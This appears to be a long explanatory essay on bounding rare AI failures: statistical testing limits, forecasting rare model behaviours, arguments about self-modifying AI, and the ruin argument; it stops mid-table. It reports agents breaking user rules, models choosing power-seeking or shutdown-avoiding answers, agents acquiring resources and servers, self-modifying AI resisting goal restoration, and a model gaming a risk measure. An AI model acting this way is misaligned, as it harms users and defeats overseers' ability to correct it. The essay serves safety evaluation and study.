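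If a benchmark counts every violation as a failure, the violation rate can't be higher than the failure rate. This limit is rarely useful. An agent fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so its violation rate on those tasks could be anything from zero to 50%. Many benchmarks check only the final result and ignore violations, so their failure rates put no limit on the violation rate.

The shape of the task-failure curve can't be assumed to hold for rule violations either. Even if the hazard of task failure fell during a run, the hazard of a violation could rise as more time passed since the user stated the rules. The two also have different causes. An agent may fail a task because it cannot solve a problem, but in SCARBench the agents knew how to make a backup and usually did so when reminded.

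Both kinds of study found that models perform worse when the same work comes with more text, so an operator can reasonably expect short tests to miss some violations that occur in long runs. Growing time horizons also increase exposure. If an operator moves from one-hour to 12-hour tasks because the agent can now do them, the violation hazard per hour of human work must fall to a twelfth of its previous level for the risk per task to stay the same, and progress in time horizons does not show that it has fallen that far.

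Measuring this would require a test that combines the two designs. It would give an agent the same job and rule at many lengths, run each version repeatedly, and record at fixed points whether the agent had broken the rule. SCARBench already has matched versions and repeated runs, but only two lengths, so it cannot show whether the hazard levels off after 6,000 tokens or keeps rising.

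## What test results can show about very long or very large deployments

After n trials without a violation, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the hazard per trial is below about 3/n. If the deployment is a thousand times as long as the test, this bound is compatible with both perfect safety and almost certain failure. To draw a stronger conclusion, the tester needs other evidence, such as a reason in the design to think the hazard is zero, or a pattern in near misses to extrapolate from.

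### The rule of three

Suppose an agent goes through n independent trials, each with the same probability ε of a violation. The chance of no violations is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−nε), which falls to 5% when nε = ln 20, or about 3. If ε were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no violations, so a tester who sees none can reject those values of ε at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A thousand trials without a violation support an ε below 0.3%, and a million support one below three in a million.

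A deployment of a billion steps with a total risk budget of 1% allows a hazard of at most 10⁻¹¹ per step. To show that an agent meets this limit, a tester needs 3/10⁻¹¹, or 300 billion, clean trials, which is 300 times the length of the deployment. At one step per second, this would take one copy about 9,500 years and 10,000 copies almost a year. An agent whose hazard is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its hazard must be almost 60 times lower. If the test produces one violation, the tester needs about 474 billion trials instead.

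These figures assume that the hazard is the same at every step. If it rises during a run, 300 billion steps in short runs provide no evidence about the millionth step of a long one. The tester can avoid this assumption by treating a whole billion-step deployment as one trial. Showing that the risk is below 1% per deployment then takes 300 clean deployments, which is again 300 billion steps, but the hazard can vary in any way within each deployment.

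Repeated tests may not be independent either. If a tester runs 100 scenarios a million times each without a violation, and each scenario nearly always ends the same way, the results support only the claim that fewer than about 3% of such scenarios lead to a violation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, a growing record of tests without failure can eventually make a cautious assessor less confident that the failure rate is low. Presumably this is because a very long record without failure also suggests that the tests are largely repeats of one another.

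### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem with flight software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that civil aircraft were commonly required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

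*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would have to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per ten-hour flight. The average wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would also be too little data for a good estimate of the risk.

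Removing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli examined records of six programs whose reliability improved as testers fixed bugs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six versions. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause failures most often first, so each later bug takes longer to appear and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

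Simulation can help if the system acts rarely but testers can run it quickly. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that acts once a day could complete the necessary tests in 1.3 years if each took a tenth of a second. Testers of AI agents can likewise run many copies at once and skip the waiting times of real work. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say that doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the results then matter more. If that program misses one violation in ten at random, a clean record supports a limit of 3.3/n instead of 3/n. A clean record is no evidence about any kind of violation that the program can never detect.

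### What a clean record predicts

An operator may want to know the chance that the next m steps will be clean. Calculating it requires a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible hazard before the test. Suppose every hazard between zero and one is equally likely, as in the earlier mixture of agents with different constant hazards. After n clean steps, the chance of m more is then

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

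When the deployment is as long as the test (m = n), the chance that it will be clean is again about 50%, and Littlewood and Strigini derive the corresponding result for running time. To have a 99% chance of completing a billion steps cleanly, the agent would need to have already completed 99 billion clean steps. A deployment 99 times as long as the test has only about a 1% chance of being clean.

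Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the amount of testing required depends on the details of the prior. With the uniform prior, 4,602 clean uses of a program give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. They then keep only two facts from that prior, a one-in-a-million chance that the hazard is below one in a million and a one-in-10,000 chance that it is below one in 10,000. Under the worst prior that agrees with both, the same 99% requires about 47,000 clean uses.

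A more optimistic prior shortens the required test, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to claim after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To do so, the assessor must believe nearly the same thing before the test starts.

A developer's past successes justify only modest confidence in its next product. If n earlier products all met a safety target and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for an AI model with new abilities.

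### Evidence for a hazard of zero

With a constant hazard, an endless run can stay safe only if the hazard is exactly zero. The uniform prior gives that value zero probability, and no amount of testing can raise that probability. The assessor can therefore have confidence in permanent safety only by starting with a positive probability, p, that the hazard is zero. If the hazard can change over time, p is the probability that its sum over all steps is finite.

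How much a clean record raises p, the probability that the agent is flawless, depends on how large the hazard would be if it were flawed. In the earlier example of an agent with a 90% chance of being flawless, 10,000 clean steps practically rule out a flaw with a hazard of one in 1,000. If the flaw's hazard is one in a billion, the same record raises p only from 90% to 90.0001%. Suppose an assessor can say only that the hazard has probability p of being zero and probability q of being positive but below some small threshold. Salako and Muhammad's worst-case analysis shows that no clean record can then raise the worst-case confidence in permanent safety above p/(p + q).

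Inspecting the design can also provide evidence for p. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that aircraft software certification works this way. The strictest level of the certification standard has 71 objectives, including checks of the requirements, the specification and the code. Assessors don't expect to find faults at this stage, so the checks must be useful because they give confidence that there are none. How much confidence they justify is still an empirical question. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that passed a group of checks might ever fail, then comparing the answers with service records. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even basic data, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

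Mathematical proof can also support a claim that the hazard is zero, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the real ones may differ. The part of a language-model agent best suited to such evidence is probably a small program between the model and the outside world, such as one that blocks every delete command. Assessors can inspect that program line by line, which they cannot do with the model's weights. The evidence covers only violations that must pass through that program.

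A prior for zero also supports deployment in stages. Rushby and colleagues note that an aircraft type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification but 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime. At first, regulators need confidence only in the next six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they count as evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for automated vehicles called "confidence bootstrapping".

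Suppose p is 90% and each stage is as long as the whole record before it. The risk in each stage is then at most 2.6%, whatever constant hazard a faulty system has, and the total risk over all stages is at most 10%. Staging does not reduce the chance that the system is faulty. It helps if the operator can survive the first violation and stop before a larger fleet repeats it, but not if even one violation is unacceptable.

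### Failed attempts at a dangerous task

Developers also test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own servers. Because complete successes are rare, some evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's failure in every test implies about a campaign of many attempts.

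The answer depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the task has k milestones, and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within B attempts is about

B × p^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes in total. There are about B^k/k! ways to place them among the B attempts, so its chance is about

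(Bp)^k/k!.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published evaluation in which two older Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If p is the same at every milestone, the chance of a model failing all 40 times is 2.5% when p is 8.8%, so the results rule out higher values of p at 97.5% confidence. The table shows the chance of completing the task when p is 8.8%.

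| Attempts | A failure erases all progress | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5% | practically certain |

The record supports up to 185 attempts with a chance of completion below 1% if failures erase all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. The gap widens for longer campaigns. To show that the chance stays below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, the evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase all progress and 16 million if the agent keeps it.

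Real agents may keep more progress than an evaluator expects. A stolen password still works after a failed attempt, and a new copy with an empty context can read the notes an earlier copy saved to disk.

All these figures assume that no attempt in deployment has a higher chance of success than in the test, whatever happened before it. The test does not check this, and limiting the average success rate is again not enough. If 1% of users know a trick that makes every attempt succeed, and all other attempts fail, the chance of finishing a two-milestone task in two attempts is 1%, compared with 0.01% for independent attempts with the same average success rate. The agent might also find a route that skips a milestone, or improve between attempts.

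### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A simple count of violations ignores how close the model came to one. If a query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, a test that samples one answer will almost always record it as safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. Their forecast has four steps:

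1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in a thousand. The second probability is the square root of the first. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries means taking another square root. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 3.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 18% for the worst of 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives reason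 to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

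The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the probability of the misaligned answer under the prompt most likely to produce it, and were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model may act differently as an agent than it does when choosing between two written options.

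The forecasts are only as accurate as the estimated probabilities, and finding rare answers by sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries when sampled once per query, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per query.

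To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using similar estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. But Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

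### A later test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested Jones and colleagues' method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

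The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in use cannot explain the errors. Schwarzer and Niekum give two other reasons a forecast can be too low. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the test data, or the test may contain no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. In another of their experiments, prompts optimised to extract a password made up only 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so their queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

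Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models to make the forecast more accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leak much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model may learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. In a separate check of longer replies, the trained models did not do this.

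Neither study tested an agent over a long run, where the risk of a step also depends on the steps before it. The forecasts also cover much smaller increases in scale than an operator may need. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by up to about three orders of magnitude, but going from a million test steps to a trillion in deployment would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

### When use changes after the test

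All these methods work best when the test resembles the deployment, and even a small difference can matter. Suppose one step in a million involves a kind of situation that the test left out, and the hazard there is one in 1,000. Those steps add 10⁻⁹ to the average hazard, which is 100 times the limit for the billion-step deployment, and the deployment then has a 63% chance of a violation. Even 300 billion clean trials would not reveal the problem if none of them included that situation. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

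Developers can reduce the gap by testing on prompts that resemble real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI does this by simulating deployment, but the simulation is less informative for rarer behaviours. Attackers who adapt to the model are harder to represent in tests, and Jones and colleagues did not study them.

After an update, operators can carry over some evidence if they can justify assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and Muhammad recount a cautious rule for failures that lead to a repair, in which operators keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. With this rule and the uniform prior, one failure roughly doubles the number of uses needed for the 99% claim, from 4,602 to 9,229.

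Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast during deployment. The operator would track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. This accounts for gradual changes in use better than a single test before release, but it gives no warning if the first query of a new kind causes a violation.

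## An argument about repeated self-modification

Each time an AI system rewrites its own code, its earlier test results may become obsolete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that such a system needs a stronger safeguard than testing, because even a small risk per rewrite makes failure nearly certain over enough rewrites. This is true if every rewrite carries at least some fixed risk. Critics dispute whether every rewrite would carry such a risk, and whether only something like mathematical proof could prevent it.

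### The premises

The argument has four parts:

1. An AI that can improve itself will rewrite its code a great many times, perhaps a billion.
2. Each rewrite has some chance of corrupting the AI's goals, even if all the earlier ones went well.
3. Over a billion rewrites, these chances add up to near certainty.
4. Safety therefore requires a way of approving rewrites whose errors do not accumulate, such as proof.

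In this argument, a step is one rewrite of the system by itself. Corrupted goals count as a violation if nobody can restore the old ones, for example because the changed system resists. With a hazard of one in a billion per rewrite, the chance of corruption over a billion rewrites is 63%. With a hazard of one in a million, the chance of avoiding corruption over a billion rewrites is about one in 10^434.

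In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post that introduces a draft paper, Yudkowsky explains the role of proof. The aim is that the risk of catastrophe "should not have a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification", meaning that once all the earlier rewrites have gone well, the next should add almost no risk. This does not require absolute certainty. Proofs have this property because they are "as strong as their axioms", so if the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is too. A test of average performance does not give this assurance. Yudkowsky limits the claim to certain changes early in development, such as those to the code that represents the AI's goals. At that stage the rewriting happens inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs about programs to be realistic.

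Current self-modifying systems rely on tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) contrasts them with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. SICA, a coding agent that edits its own codebase, went from solving 17% of a set of software tasks to 53%. Another agent, DGM, went from 20% to 50% on a different set. A third, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. These results show that tests can help a system become more capable. But a coding score is weak evidence about a system's goals, so a rewrite that slightly changed those goals could pass.

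### Risks that fall with each rewrite

The second premise, that each rewrite has some risk, is too weak to show that failure is nearly certain. If the risks are 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on, they total about 1.1%, however many rewrites follow. Lasting safety is possible in any endless run if the risks fall fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Defenders of the argument ask what would make the risk per rewrite fall. A system that becomes more capable could check each rewrite more carefully, but only if it or its designers chose to make the extra effort. It might instead accept a risk of one in 10 billion each time and use its computing power for something else. The total risk over a billion rewrites would then be about 9.5%, and it would keep rising with further rewrites. People or weaker AIs could help with the checking, but they would have to keep up with a system that was quickly surpassing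 them.

Wu and colleagues offer one concrete answer, a shrinking error budget. They replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests and separate the search for promising changes from the test that confirms them. The budget limits the total chance of wrongly accepting a change, so proof is not the only way to stop errors from accumulating.

However, the limit covers only the objective that the tests measure. A rewrite can improve the average score and still introduce a rare, disastrous flaw. Wu and colleagues say their short demonstration shows that the procedure can adopt changes but does not establish its error rate over a long run.

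Another approach uses Ville's inequality. Suppose a number between zero and one measures the danger that the AI will lose its goals, where one means it has lost them. If the AI made only changes that did not raise this number on average, the chance of ever losing its goals would be at most the number's starting value. The AI could take a risk if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks by the same amount. This would bound the risk without any proof about the code, but nobody knows how to calculate such a number for a real AI, so the inequality mostly restates what a solution has to achieve.

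### Flaws that later versions might repair

The argument also depends on a bad rewrite being permanent. Software developers often find a bug several versions after it appeared, and an AI that is improving should become better at finding its own bugs. A flaw that the fourth version misses might be obvious to the tenth, in which case it would count as an error but not yet a violation.

Some flaws could prevent their own repair. If a rewrite damages the part of the system that judges rewrites, the system may judge the damage to be correct, reject the change that would fix it, and approve further bad changes. An AI may also be less likely to fix a flaw in its goals than a flaw in its abilities. If it becomes worse at mathematics, its wrong answers give it evidence of a problem and a reason to fix it. An AI whose goals have changed may still work perfectly well. It may even know what its designers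 intended, but that knowledge does not by itself make it want to return to the old goals.

Suppose one rewrite in 1,000 introduces a flaw, and later versions repair 99% of these flaws before they do permanent harm. The hazard falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 per rewrite, and the half-life rises from 693 rewrites to about 69,300. That is a large gain, but over a billion rewrites, the unrepaired flaws would still make permanent harm almost certain.

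Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that self-concealing flaws are the biggest concern, but expects developers to be able to avoid them. Such a flaw has to leave the program working almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goals, a much more specific effect than an ordinary bug has. Old versions can also monitor new ones, and Christiano considers it unlikely that one unexpected situation would defeat several supervising systems at once.

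The experiments on correlated failure make this last claim doubtful if the supervisors are closely related to the system they watch. Successive versions of an AI may differ more than copies of one model do, but they would probably share many blind spots.

### One flaw in every version

A flaw in the original design may affect every rewrite, so failures at different rewrites may not be independent. If an AI with a sound way of judging changes never corrupts its goals, the total risk can't exceed the chance that the AI's way of judging changes is faulty, even over a billion rewrites.

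Early successes are then evidence that the design is sound, but a short run of them is almost no evidence against a fault that rarely causes failures.

This objection corrects the premise but fits Yudkowsky's conclusion well. Proof replaces many separate risks with one shared risk. If the axioms have a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, and nothing else can fail, the total risk is at most 5%, whether there is one rewrite or a billion. The argument also holds even if the rewrites aren't independent, as long as the hazard stays above some fixed level. A critic has to show that the hazard of a sound design is zero, or at least falls fast enough.

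### Fewer changes

Christiano also calls the talk of "billions" of changes misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient. By then, the AI is so much better at designing AI that its earlier design work is obsolete, and it can replace the original safeguards with better ones. The original safeguards would therefore have to last for "tens" of changes at most. The table shows how much the number of changes matters if each change has an independent risk.

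| Number of changes | Chance of corruption at 1% per change | Chance of corruption at 0.1% per change | Risk per change that keeps the total below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | practically certain | practically certain | 1 in 100 billion |

Developers could plausibly test for a risk of one in 1,000, but not for one in 100 billion.

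Grouping 100 million small edits into a single change doesn't reduce the total risk if each edit has its own independent risk. Christiano replies that a normal software release contains many small features, and that the failures of related changes are highly correlated, so the number of edits is a poor guide to the risk. Developers can also test the release as a whole. A system that waits to install changes until they add up to a 30% improvement still always runs at 77% or more of the efficiency it could have had.

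Christiano concludes that people can leave the problem to an AI that reasons as well as they do. Such an AI would judge the reliability of a new design as well as a human engineer could. If it also shared human values, it would strike the right balance between caution and speed. It might not be confident enough to change much, and less careful competitors could then overtake it. Christiano accepts this possibility but doubts that working out the answer in advance would save much time. The argument depends on the first AI having the right values and sound judgment, so it covers how those values last, not how developers instil them.

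An AI might also decide not to improve itself. In his essay *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI that creates a more capable successor takes the same risk as people who create AI, because the successor may have different goals. He says in a Lawfare podcast that the danger of runaway self-improvement is lower if AIs come to understand this risk first.

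This kind of caution would probably do more to stop an AI from building a radically different successor than to stop smaller changes, such as learning new facts or running more copies. But the risks of smaller changes also add up. If each change has a 0.1% risk of failure and a benefit that seems worth it, an AI that judges each one separately will accept them all, and after 693 changes the chance of at least one failure is about 50%. To avoid this, the AI has to consider the risk of the whole series.

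Suppose a person's mind runs as software, and the person wants to become much more intelligent without losing their values. Ordinary careful reasoning might give them enough confidence to make a few changes to the software, but hardly enough to make a billion. They would have to stop early, risk becoming someone else, or find a more reliable method.

### Approving a successor nobody can predict

Researchers looked for such a method in their work on *tiling agents*. A property tiles if each version of an agent passes it on to the next, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began with agents that use formal logic and approve building very similar agents with the same goals.

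The first version of an AI cannot inspect the millionth, whose design may be far beyond its understanding. MIRI calls reasoning about such successors *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. The first version would have to show that every version builds only safe successors, without knowing what those successors will do.

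Suppose a logical agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. By *Löb's theorem*, a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A system that could prove that statement for every P could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So the agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself this way. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

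One way around this obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms, which its predecessor can prove sound. But the axioms then weaken with every generation, and a simple chain of this kind ends after a fixed number of generations. Yudkowsky reports technical methods that avoid the obstacle in some settings, but the central problem of how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities remained open. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that an agent can prove that its successors will have safety proofs, instead of proving directly that they will be safe.

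Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch theorems based on it. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*: they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

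The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. The environment must not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, since that could give the agent a reason to change. In the first theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, so it never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict. A second theorem lets the agent decide one situation at a time but assumes that its separate decisions already fit together. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones.

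These theorems cover only whether an agent would want to change its goals. The model assumes that self-modifications always work as intended, but in practice an agent that does not want to change its goals could still damage them through a programming mistake. The theorems therefore do not limit the total risk of corruption from a rewrite.

### What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof that a rewrite preserves the AI's goals does not show that the goals were right. If the designers left something important out of the formal definition of those goals, every successor can satisfy the definition and still cause harm. The proof also depends on how accurately it describes the computer and the outside world. Yudkowsky notes that logic describes a chip much better than it describes most real environments.

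The proof checker may have a bug, which would affect every rewrite in the same way, whereas hardware faults can occur at random each time. Demski and colleagues set hardware faults aside by assuming that the hardware runs the software correctly. If a fault had a one-in-a-trillion chance of letting a corrupted rewrite through each time, the risk over a billion rewrites would be only 0.1%. Over an endless series, the risk would still be 100%, so proof makes risk accumulate much more slowly but doesn't stop it.

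Learning is a larger gap. An AI that takes in new information changes its later behaviour without changing its code, so proofs about code changes alone would not cover this. Locking the code that defines the goals and letting only the AI's beliefs change may not be enough, because the goals may depend on concepts that those beliefs define. The gap is even larger for today's language models, because their behaviour comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet write down the theorem that a new set of those numbers would have to satisfy.

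## What certain eventual failure implies for a decision to deploy

Even if an agent will almost surely commit a violation one day, the decision to deploy it depends on how much harm it adds to what would happen anyway and on what it achieves before then. This comparison matters even when the harm would be total and permanent, because in practice the alternatives carry risks too. Some writers argue that it is pointless in that case, and they would be right if the world would otherwise last forever.

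### The ruin argument

A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table and win it back. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call a loss of this kind *ruin*. They argue that if an action might ruin society as a whole, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and that its supporters have to provide the proof. Their argument has four premises:

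1. Someone who takes a small risk of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it again will be ruined with probability one.
2. If the risk is reasonable once, it is just as reasonable the next time, so accepting it once means accepting the whole series.
3. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm, added up over time, is infinite.
4. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

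They conclude that cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains and losses by their probabilities, does not apply to ruin, and that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

Taleb and colleagues confine this rule to harm that is both irreversible and *systemic*, meaning that it can spread through the whole system. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power because engineers have studied nuclear accidents at length and the damage, though it can devastate a region, stays far from global. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and end up in almost everyone's food. The neurologist Steven Novella disagrees about the crops, arguing in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) that ecosystems settle into a new balance even after an invasive species arrives. Their dispute is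 about biology, and the ruin argument could be sound even if the crops are harmless.

Most of the violations discussed so far would fall outside the rule. A deleted inbox may be impossible to recover, but the loss is limited to its owner. The rule could cover a large fleet of agents that control power grids or payment systems, especially if they share a model, because the same fault could then appear in all of them at once.

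### Testing the premises

The first premise holds if the risk per exposure stays above a fixed level, but "eventually" may be a long time. At one chance in 10,000 per exposure, the figure Taleb and colleagues use, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 exposures. Ten exposures carry a total risk of about 0.1%.

The second premise describes a real trap, and an AI falls into the same one if it judges each change to itself separately. But people can decide in advance to take ten such risks and then stop, so the premise is a better argument for a risk budget than for refusing every risk.

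If ruin counts as infinite harm and every option has some chance of ruin, then every option has infinite expected harm, and the rule cannot rank a one-in-ten chance of ruin as worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance. Novella imagines a physics experiment that could give the world cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth. Novella would take that chance, and notes that fusion would reduce other dangers, such as climate change. Novella also objects that banning one farming technology means heavier use of others, which may be riskier.

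Taleb and colleagues reply to several such objections. Their rule would not stop people from crossing the road, they say, because a pedestrian risks only one life, which must end anyway, and the mistake does not spread to others. They add that the rule would not forbid every small movement that might conceivably set off a catastrophe, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so the risk is practically zero. They compare the claim that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and say that better economic and agricultural policies would do more to reduce hunger. When the world already faces a threat of ruin, they would rather remove the cause than add a new technology to fight it.

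As conceded in the reply about natural variations, a probability can be above zero and still too small to matter. Deciding how small is small enough requires comparing risks. Removing a cause is sensible when people understand the remedy less well than the threat, but judging that also requires a comparison, and removal may not be possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological growth is not safe once any risky technology exists. In their analysis, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero, because growth can bring protective technology sooner and make people willing to pay more for safety.

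In the reply about pedestrians, a person's death is a finite loss because every life ends anyway. By the same reasoning, ruin is an infinite loss only if society would otherwise have lasted forever, which the argument assumes.

### Adding a hazard to a world that already has some

Suppose a world has a constant hazard of ruin λ per year from other causes, and a deployment adds a constant hazard ε. If both are small, they practically never strike in the same year. The two causes then race each other, as a violation and a safe stop did earlier, and the deployment causes a share

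ε/(ε + λ)

of all eventual ruin. It also shortens the expected future from 1/λ years to 1/(ε + λ) years. The loss is ε/(ε + λ) of the original length, so the same fraction answers both questions.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who also wrote about the half-life of AI agents, has estimated hazards of this kind for humanity. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord reasons that the natural risk cannot be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. At that level of risk, the chance of surviving so long would be about two in a billion. Ord estimates the natural risk at one in 10,000 per century. The rule of three would support only an upper limit of 0.15% per century, so his lower figure must rest on other evidence. The survival record is also weaker evidence than an ordinary test, because a species can only observe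 its own survival. Ord estimates the risk from all causes at one in six for this century.

The first estimate is about one in a million per year. The second is about one in 550 per year, if the risk is spread evenly over time and assumed to continue at that rate. The table shows what a deployment adds in each case.

| Hazard added per year | Share of ruin caused, background 1 in a million | Expected time lost | Share of ruin caused, background 1 in 550 | Expected time lost |
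|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 1 year | 0.000000055% | 10 seconds |
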